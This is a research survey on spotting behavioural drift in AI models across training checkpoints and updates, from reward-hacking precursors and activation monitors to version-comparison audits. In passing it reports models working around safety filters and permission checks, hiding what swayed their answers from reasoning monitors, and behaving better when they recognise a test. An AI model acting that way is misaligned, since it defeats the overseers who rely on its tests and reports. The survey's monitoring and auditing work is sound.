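Other research has looked for signs that appear before misconduct. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) presents a diagnostic score for an early stage of reward hacking. The researchers measured it on a fixed set of programming cases at every saved checkpoint, then asked each checkpoint the general questions from the emergent misalignment work. The score accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers between checkpoints. That correlation is weak evidence on its own, because both measures rose during training and many unrelated measures do too.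 The stronger evidence is that the score began to rise about 45 steps before the rate of misaligned answers did. To use this warning, a contractor would need checkpoints less than 45 steps apart, and would first have to find out whether the lead is similar for its own model and task.

One general test of misconduct is not enough. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a version of o3-mini trained to cheat became more deceptive about its use of tools as reinforcement learning went on, while the ordinary version became less deceptive. Both versions scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

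### Reading the model's reasoning at each checkpoint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check that text for problems. This works only if the reasoning includes what influenced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) ran a small study of whether this changes during training, using checkpoints released by Golechha and colleagues. They asked each checkpoint to choose a software library for a task and added a passing remark, such as that the library's managers treated volunteers badly. When the remark changed the model's choice, a monitor read the reasoning and judged whether the remark had played a part.

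For the 7B Olmo model, the monitor detected the influence in 75% of cases before reinforcement learning and in 25% after 1,200 steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, detection stayed between 88% and 94%. Duzan and Cooper Stickland present these results as an illustration, not strong evidence, because they had few checkpoints and few cases at each one. The full experiment has 88 combinations of task and remark. If each ran once, the last Olmo figure is based on about 19 changed choices. They also note that learning to cheat on programming tests may have little to do with being swayed by a remark.

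Their main experiment, on seven finished models, gives a firmer reason for caution. In two of four kinds of task, the monitor detected an influence 41 to 46 percentage points less often when it came as a casual aside than when the user had ordered the model to act on it and hide that it had done so. In one kind of task, a system prompt intended to reduce bias lowered detection further, from 16% to 5%, although the asides still swayed the model. If the headquarters told its model to concentrate on operational factors, the model's reasoning might stop mentioning an officer's hint about what the commander wanted to hear, while its rankings still followed the hint.

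### What developers publish about checkpoints

Developers report far more about finished models than about how those models behaved during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, says that the company saves snapshots at various points in training, but the card's results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. The card also covers reward hacking and lying in the environments used for reinforcement learning, so Anthropic does examine behaviour during training. A military customer that wanted to know when a behaviour appeared would probably have to ask for results from earlier snapshots in its contract.

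Some behaviour is too rare for checkpoint tests to catch reliably. While monitoring internal use of the model, Anthropic found it working around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a task. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored. Even if the test conditions matched that use, 500 answers at a checkpoint would have at most a 5% chance of including such a case.

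### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that the model behaves in a test as it would in use. Current models often recognise tests, as OpenAI's replayed conversations showed, and Anthropic's figures suggest that this affects what they do. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity checks each transcript for signs that the model took the situation for a test. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that this recognition was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in November, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

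These percentages do not show whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, and cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing on that question. If the model behaved perfectly whenever recognition shaped its choice, and the other tests were typical, a measured misconduct rate of 1% would mean a true rate of about 1.8%. That error would be tolerable for many purposes, but it could be far larger if the model mainly recognised the most dangerous scenarios, because those tests would then show almost nothing about how it acts in a real crisis.

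Golechha and colleagues found some evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. They added sentences to the instructions of an Olmo model that had learned to cheat. Sentences suggesting that the model was being tested reduced its misconduct more than sentences asking it to behave well. The differences were small and the researchers tried only two models, so they are not confident in the effect.

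When a model is tested repeatedly during training, changes in how often it recognises tests matter as much as how often it recognises them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10% of the tests early in training and 50% later, the measured rate of misconduct will fall from 3.6% to 2%. A plot of the results would show steady improvement, although the model's conduct in real use had not changed.

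It is difficult to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested. Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they are probably in a test, and Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models. But Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put such thoughts into words. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that two measures gave conflicting results for that model. It mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, while results from the auditing tool Petri suggested the reverse. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

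Besides replaying real conversations, developers can train a model for consistency. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes a more direct method, in which Anthropic searches the model's activations for signs that it recognises a test without saying so, then suppresses those signals and studies the effect. If the model misbehaves more after suppression, the ordinary test results probably understated its misconduct, though changing the activations may also disturb other behaviour.

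At every checkpoint, the contractor could give the model a mix of old patrol reports and reports written as tests, then plot how often the model recognises a test alongside how often it misbehaves. If misconduct falls while recognition rises, the contractor should count this as progress only if misconduct also falls on the reports that the model takes to be real.

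## Detecting behavioural change from a model's internal activity

A model that detects a test may change its answer, but it still has to compute that answer, and its activations may reveal information missing from the answer. Reading activations also takes little compute or labour, because the model doesn't have to generate text and nobody has to judge the result. However, it is hard to work out what the thousands of activation values in each layer mean.

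### Traits as directions

In a model with 8 billion weights, one layer might represent each piece of text by 4,096 activations. Researchers can treat these activations as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and they have found that many traits correspond roughly to directions in it. The further the point lies in the "sycophancy" direction, for example, the more the model tends to flatter.

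The headquarters' contractor could use contrasting prompts to find such a direction. It would give the model the same patrol reports twice, once with an instruction to state every doubt and once with an instruction to leave doubts out. It would then average the activations for each instruction and subtract one average from the other. Anything common to both sets, such as the convoy, largely cancels out, so the remainder mostly reflects the difference between careful and careless reporting.

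Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) under the careful instruction and (1, 2) under the careless one. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, −1), and dividing that by its length, √5, gives a direction of about (0.89, −0.45). To score new activations, the contractor multiplies each one by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. If ordinary reports produced average activations of (2, 2) before fine-tuning and (1.5, 2.5) afterwards, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.22. The model has therefore moved towards carelessness, perhaps before omitting any caveats from its reports.

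In 2025 Chen and colleagues automated this method and named the resulting directions persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers use one prompt to make the model show a trait and another to make it show the opposite. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only answers that pass on both. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that these vectors can be used to predict and control how narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's personality.

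Researchers use a method called steering to test whether a direction affects behaviour or merely accompanies it. They add its vector to the model's activations while the model generates text. If adding the sycophancy vector makes the answers more flattering, the direction helps cause sycophancy.

A monitor that uses directions from the original model also depends on those directions keeping their meaning during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 7B. They could extract persona vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors still steered the finished chat model. However, the similarity between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. An old direction can therefore remain useful while becoming less exact. *What Models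 Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, leaves open whether its map of traits would still hold after fine-tuning. It also found that the standard procedure cannot extract a direction for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes works instead.

A direction also captures any other difference between the two sets of prompts. If the careless instruction produces shorter summaries, the "carelessness" score will partly measure length.

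### Trait-space monitoring

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) combined several directions into an alarm for emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow task. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

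For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that ask for it and five that ask for the opposite, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. This gave 150 sets of activations on each side, recorded just before the model starts to answer. If h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ are the averages of the two sides, the direction for trait t is:

**dₜ = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) ÷ ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖**

The double bars stand for length, so every direction has length 1. All seven directions come from the model before fine-tuning and stay fixed after that.

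Every ten training steps, the researchers run 115 neutral prompts through the latest checkpoint. The prompts cover subjects from neural networks to loneliness, and none of them mentions the traits. If h̄(k) is the average of the activations at checkpoint k, the score for each trait and its change since the start are:

**sₜ(k) = h̄(k) · dₜ**

**Δsₜ(k) = sₜ(k) − sₜ(0)**

The dot means multiplying and adding in the same way as in the two-number example. The seven changes, each divided by ‖h̄(0)‖, form the drift vector. This division makes models comparable, because typical activations can be about 80 times as large in one model as in another.

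The researchers used the seven numbers to predict how often a model gives misaligned answers. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on four datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and harmless mathematics. At each of 624 checkpoints, they recorded the drift vector, asked the model 72 open questions and had GPT-4o judge the answers. They then used this data to train a separate regressor for each model, a program that learns to predict one quantity from others, to predict the percentage of misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm when the prediction exceeds 6%.

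The test used three other datasets, including risky financial advice, and produced 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs. At 217 of the checkpoints, more than 6% of the answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of these dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms at 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). The 95% confidence intervals are 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms.

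The monitor gave little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the model crossed the threshold 4 times, at the same checkpoint 16 times, and too late 4 times. It was therefore on time in 20 runs, but the average lead was less than one training step. Nghiem and colleagues recommend the monitor mainly as a way to decide, with little computation, which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

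The 6% threshold is also too lenient for the headquarters, whose limit of one dangerous recommendation in 10,000 is 600 times lower. The monitor might never raise an alarm during training, even if the model exceeded that limit many times over. The labels are approximate, too. If all 72 answers are usable, a fifth misaligned answer changes a checkpoint's label from safe to dangerous.

### Simpler measurements and a harmless comparison

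The researchers compared the seven traits with simpler measurements from the same checkpoints:

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Position on the main axis of drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the change in activations, whatever its direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

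The main axis is the single combination of traits that best describes how the models drifted. It accounts for 78.6% of the variation between runs, and models that move along it mostly become less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. But two Llama models with different full drift vectors ended up at nearly the same point on this axis, and one gave 4.0% misaligned answers while the other gave 29.2%.

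The choice of traits also matters. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone led to the same decisions as all seven traits. Another set of three, chosen because it generalised best across models in the calibration data, missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint in the test.

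The headline result also depends on the type of regressor, in this case a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A simpler linear method using the same seven numbers missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and had a false alarm rate of 21.1%. Another tree-based method missed almost as few dangerous checkpoints as the random forest but had a false alarm rate of 11.6% in the test, and the calibration data had not clearly favoured either of the two. A contractor's own monitor would therefore probably do somewhat worse than 1.8% and 2.0%.

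Harmless fine-tuning also changes activations, so an alarm might only show that training has happened. To check this, the researchers took a dataset of reckless stories about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts. They then fine-tuned each model separately on the two versions. By the end, the models trained on reckless stories gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, while those trained on safety-conscious stories stayed below 1%. The harmless training moved Llama's drift vector 72% as far as the reckless training did, but the misalignment rate the monitor predicted was only 21% as high. Across all checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and had a false alarm rate of 0.9%. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

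### When the monitor needs recalibration

Those results apply to fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Performance fell when the researchers changed the conditions without recalibrating:

| Change since calibration | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---:|
| New datasets only | 1.8% |
| Reworded prompts for extracting the traits | 8.8% |
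| Fine-tuning of all the weights | 21.7% |
| A larger Qwen model | 100% |
| A starting model that was already misaligned | 100% |

Fine-tuning all the weights made the drift level off within 10 steps instead of about 60, and the monitor tended to predict too little misalignment. For the larger Qwen model, calibrating the monitor on that model's own data cut the miss rate to 16.4%. But the monitor missed nothing on Phi-4, a new model of similar size from another family.

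Recalibration didn't solve the problem of the misaligned starting model. With alarm thresholds between 5% and 15%, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint. The drift vector measures change since the start, so it is close to zero for a model that was misaligned from the start and stayed so. The headquarters' contractor would need to test the starting model's behaviour thoroughly before using it as a baseline.

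Calibration also requires examples of bad behaviour. When the researchers left all harmful-advice datasets out of the calibration data and tested the monitor on them, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. Leaving out the reckless sports stories as well raised this to 68%, because the calibration data then had no dangerous checkpoints for two of the four models and only three for a third. To calibrate a monitor for the headquarters, the contractor would have to train several copies of its model to misbehave, preferably in ways that matter there, such as hiding doubts about a target's identity. It would have to repeat this for each new model, possibly every 30 days.

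The experiments did not cover reinforcement learning, deliberately hidden triggers or models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers used activations partly to make the monitor less affected by such differences in behaviour, but they do not claim that it would catch a model that changes both its behaviour and its internal activity during a test.

### When dangerous checkpoints are rare

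Nearly half the checkpoints in the test were dangerous, so 213 of the monitor's 218 alarms were correct. A contractor that trains on carefully checked summaries should see far fewer dangerous checkpoints. If p is the share that are dangerous, the share of alarms that are true is:

**true alarms = 0.982p ÷ (0.982p + 0.02(1 − p))**

If one checkpoint in 1,000 is dangerous, a set of 100,000 would include 100 dangerous ones. The monitor would catch about 98 of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms on the other 99,900, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

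| Share of checkpoints that are dangerous | Share of alarms that are true |
|---:|---:|
| 46%, as in the test | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% |

The 5% is uncertain. About 20% of alarms would be true if the false alarm rate were 0.4%, the low end of its confidence interval, and about 2% if it were 4.4%, the high end. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Showing that a monitor achieves this would take 2,995 independent safe checkpoints without a false alarm, about 12 times as many as the researchers had.

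False alarms may be rarer in practice than in the test. All five came from runs that later became dangerous, so they could count as early warnings. The 12 runs that stayed harmless produced none over 156 checkpoints, but all 12 used the same dataset of number sequences, which hardly changed the models' activations. Even if the checkpoints were independent, zero false alarms in 156 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%.

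It may be acceptable for most alarms to be false if each one takes little work to check. With 50 checkpoints a month and one in 1,000 dangerous, the contractor would investigate about one false alarm a month and encounter a dangerous checkpoint about once every 20 months. One hundred test answers would almost certainly reveal a misalignment rate above 6%, if the model doesn't recognise the test. Alarms are much more disruptive if each one stops a system already in use.

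### Comparing the insides of two models

Trait monitors measure only traits chosen in advance. Model diffing compares the internal representations of two models in the hope of finding changes nobody thought to look for.

One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks a model's activations down into a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers infer its meaning from the texts that activate it most. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen, steered the model with each of the top 1,000, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on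 speech by morally questionable characters.

This feature became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment test still showed 0%. The test detected the problem only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in the model that OpenAI had trained to cheat on programming tasks, which had also scored 0% on that test. A clean behavioural test is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a warning from the model's activations. If 150 of 3,000 headquarters summaries (5%) were bad, a contractor might detect the problem in the activations before it showed in the model's answers.

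OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their task was fairly easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, they could produce it readily, and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment questions, the toxic persona feature was still in the top 100. But someone would have had to read through those 100 features and recognise which ones mattered.

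A comparison with harmless training can shorten the list. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a comparison that cancels out shifts caused only by training on a particular subject. The researchers then select by hand from the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each subject. At the headquarters, the comparison could remove features for local place names and leave any that concern hiding doubts.

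### Crosscoders and their artefacts

An autoencoder made for one model may describe a very different one poorly. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models, with a separate direction in each model for every feature. The lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses the feature. For models A and B, with directions d_A and d_B, model A's share is:

**share of A = ‖d_A‖ ÷ (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)**

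A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a share close to 1 suggests that only model A has it.

This measure can be misleading. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of a small Gemma model. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most were artefacts. The usual training method penalises long directions, so it can shrink a feature's direction to zero in the base model even when the feature is weakly present there. The crosscoder may also represent the same concept in the base model through a combination of other features. A contractor could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had created a tendency to favour strikes when the old model already had it. A different training method, which keeps only the most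 active features, greatly reduced the problem.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models from different developers, which matters to a headquarters that may replace one supplier's model with another's. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model. When they compared Llama and Qwen, they found a Qwen feature that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Earlier research had led them to expect political features like these. They also found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

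Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied with the crosscoder's random starting point. All three runs with the main settings found the broad Chinese Communist Party feature, but only two found the American one. Anthropic, which supported the research, warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of features. Reviewing 3,000 at two minutes each would take an analyst 100 hours. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using crosscoders to find candidates, then checking each one by steering and testing the model.

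### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A much simpler comparison can sometimes reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens of each sample, then translated it into related words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model's output. The words and the steered output often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the related words included "stocks", "investments" and "high".

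The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of them. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Agents with the internal results got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the best agent without them.

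Those figures probably exaggerate what the method would achieve on an ordinary update. The traces seem to come from overfitting, because every example in a narrow dataset shares the same subject and the model learns to represent it even when processing unrelated text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent reliably identified even the broad aim of the training. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left few or no traces. A monthly update trained only on patrol reports might leave traces that are easy to read, but a supplier's general update probably would not. Someone who wanted to hide harmful training data could also mix it with ordinary text.

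### What a buyer of a closed model can do

All these methods require activations, and model diffing requires them from both versions. In practice, this means having both sets of weights or relying on someone who does. An armed force that uses an open model can keep every version and run the comparisons itself. If it can use a closed model only through a supplier's interface, it cannot calculate a drift vector, train a crosscoder or look for traces of fine-tuning. The gap between 91% and 39% gives a rough idea of how much is lost without activations when the training was narrow.

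The buyer can still read what the supplier publishes. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests during training. Anthropic also reports that the internal representations of the later Claude Sonnet 5 seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Without access to the activations, a headquarters cannot check whether this holds for its own patrol reports.

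A contract could require the supplier to make the measurements. The buyer might provide 115 prompts based on its own reports and ask for the drift vector and calibration results for every new version. Seven numbers per version would reveal very little about the supplier's weights. The supplier would also have to train the misaligned copies needed for calibration, because the buyer cannot do this without the weights or a fine-tuning service that permits it.

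The buyer would then have to trust that the supplier had measured the version it delivered, and had not repeated the measurement with different settings until the result looked good. An independent inspector could take the measurement on the supplier's premises and compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights with one from the system in service. Under the Pentagon's test manual, testers should seek access to trained parameters, and that access would make such inspections possible. Without it, the headquarters has to rely on comparing the outputs of the two versions.

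## Testing whether two versions of a model behave differently

A supplier sends the headquarters a new version of its model but keeps the weights and activations to itself. The staff can still give both versions the same test reports and compare the answers. If the old version got 90% of the reports right and the new one gets 92%, the update looks like an improvement. But these percentages don't show which reports each version got right. With 1,000 test reports, they could come from these invented counts:

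| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 65 errors and introduced 45. Of the answers that used to be right, 5% are now wrong, and these make up more than half of the new version's errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls this 5% the negative flip rate. The researchers found no signal that worked universally to predict which answers would flip. The staff therefore need to run both versions on the same reports and compare the answers one by one.

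Some flips are noise, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an earlier comparison of ChatGPT models in which the same version gave different answers to the same question 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model. If 45 right answers become wrong after an update, but 30 become wrong when the old version is run again, the update probably explains only about 15 of the 45 flips.

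### Errors where people have stopped looking

New errors can do more harm than old ones because people learn where a system is reliable. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

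The researchers tested the idea with an online game in which paid workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Workers who always accepted Marvin's recommendation would have earned nothing on average, so to make money they had to learn when it failed, for example on blue squares.

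Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. The workers' results improved if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but otherwise they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the updated version's weaknesses. The workers saw at once whether each decision was right. Officers would probably take longer to adjust, because they may wait weeks to find out or never find out at all.

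The same could happen at the headquarters. Suppose all 100 of the old version's errors concerned translated intercepts, which officers check closely. They catch 90% of these errors, so ten get past them. The 45 new errors concern drone reports, where officers catch only 20% of errors because they have come to trust these reports. About 40 of the new version's errors get past review, four times as many as before, although the model makes fewer errors overall.

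Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of previously correct answers that remain correct. In the table it is 855/900, or 95%. When they retrained a simple program for predicting hospital deaths on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its predictions improved overall, but the score was only 40%. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance. A contractor that trains the headquarters model could add the same penalty. A buyer of a closed model can only measure the score and warn officers where the new errors occur.

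### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of two versions shows how easily testers can mistake one kind of change for another. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. In one, they told the models to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Some journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

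AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticised the first version of the study, which had tested only prime numbers, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. When the critics tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". They argued that GPT-4 had never been good at telling primes from composites and that its default guess had changed.

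The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised study with 500 primes and 500 composites. The June version called 98.7% of the 1,000 numbers composite, which supports the critics, but the March version did much better than guessing. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. The critics excluded numbers with small factors. The revised study drew composites at random, so more than half would typically be even, and the March version could recognise those.

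The critics also distinguish what a model can do (capability) from what it does in response to a particular prompt (behaviour). Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. Most of the larger drop seen with the instruction therefore came from the June version ignoring it, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The study also counted generated code as a failure if it didn't run exactly as written. The June version had started adding text around its code, so code counted as a failure might have been correct.

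Co-author James Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. A user may have problems either way. For example, if the headquarters' map software is built to read a bare grid reference and the new version of the model adds a polite sentence, the software may fail even though the reference is right.

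Chen and colleagues also measured mismatch, the share of prompts on which the two versions gave different final answers. On another mathematical task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed. Mismatch can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, so it is useful for reports about convoys that nobody searched. It doesn't show which version is right, but officers could start by reading the cases where the versions disagree.

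### Behavioural Shift Auditing

A tester who checks the results of a comparison between two versions every day, and stops as soon as a difference looks significant, will raise too many false alarms. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks is 64%.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that avoids this problem. The test sends each prompt to the approved baseline version and to the new one. A program then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for the behaviour of interest, such as toxicity. At the headquarters, the score might measure how strongly a summary favours a strike.

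The test works like a gambler who bets that the two versions behave differently. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier scores how to tell the versions apart, and its output for the next pair of scores determines how much the gambler wins or loses. If b is the baseline's score and b′ the new version's, then:

**new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) ÷ e^ε**

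The tolerance, ε, sets how much change the tester will accept. The output of φ must stay between −½ and ½, so the gambler cannot lose everything in one bet. The network learns only from past answers, so it cannot adapt to the next pair before the gambler bets on it.

If the versions differ by no more than ε, no betting strategy can make money on average, so the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% no matter how often the tester checks the results. For a limit of 1%, the threshold is 100.

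Suppose φ(b) − φ(b′) is 0.1 for every report. In reality it would vary, but the constant value shows what the tolerance does:

| Tolerance ε | Change in wealth per report | Reports before an alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | +10% | 32 |
| 0.05 | +4.6% | 67 |
| 0.1 | −0.5% | No alarm |

The guarantee covers one comparison of two versions. If a new version arrives every month and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there could be a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the limit to 1% reduces the yearly chance to 11%. In the example with no tolerance, it also raises the number of reports needed from 32 to 49.

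### What the audits detected

Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights to remove their safety training, saving ten checkpoints of each. They then compared every checkpoint with its original on prompts that tend to provoke toxic answers. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected almost 80% of the changes even for the checkpoints closest to the original. Larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. When they compared each original model with itself, using up to 4,000 prompts, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

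A second experiment tested whether fine-tuning Llama 3 on each of five sets of ordinary tasks affected its toxicity. Average toxicity rose. The most toxic model had trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, and it was more toxic than a comparison model deliberately trained to refuse less. At low tolerances, the test detected all five fine-tuned models every time with 4,000 prompts. It detected a model less often as the tolerance approached that model's true distance from the original.

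The third experiment compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a better translator. The test nearly always detected the difference within 100 prompts. Since the test can raise an alarm when a model has improved, staff at the headquarters would still have to find out whether a change is harmful.

Choosing ε is difficult because it is a distance between two sets of scores, and few officers would know whether 0.01 is a lot. The researchers suggest basing it on the measured distance for a change that the user already accepts. Altering Llama 3's sampling settings, for instance, gave a distance of 0.0038. With that tolerance, and given the limits on φ, a change that affects fewer than about 1 in 260 answers can never push the distance above ε. The headquarters accepts at most one dangerous recommendation in 10,000, so a new version could exceed that limit many times over and remain within the tolerance.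 The acceptance test based on the zero-failure formula is therefore still necessary.

The test also needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, and Richter and colleagues note that nobody has one for some important behaviours, such as deception. The test can also miss a change that appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger.

### How large a hidden change could be

When a test detects no change, the staff need to know how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan calculates the smallest change that a comparison would detect 80% of the time. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, one setup could detect a shift of about 3 percentage points. Detecting a shift half that size would take four times as many questions. Kaplan counts only the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings, as independent evidence.

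Most of the noise came from the tested models, and little came from the AI model that scored their answers. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better scorer. The scorer's biases also largely cancel out if they affect both versions equally, but a change the scorer cannot detect would still not show up in the scores.

Kaplan tested the method on two small open models after fine-tuning them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One set of questions measured how often a model declined to gain more resources or influence than its task required. The table shows the change for Qwen3.5-9B, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

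| Share of training advice that was harmful | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

When the model wrote out its reasoning first, its answers showed little of the change until nearly all the training advice was harmful. Suppliers and users can shorten or switch off reasoning to save time, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default reasoning setting for its programming assistant. The headquarters should compare versions at every reasoning setting it might use, including any it would switch to in an emergency.

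An overall score could also have hidden the problem. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the combined score did not change, even though two of the seven clearly did.

### Noticing a change nobody announced

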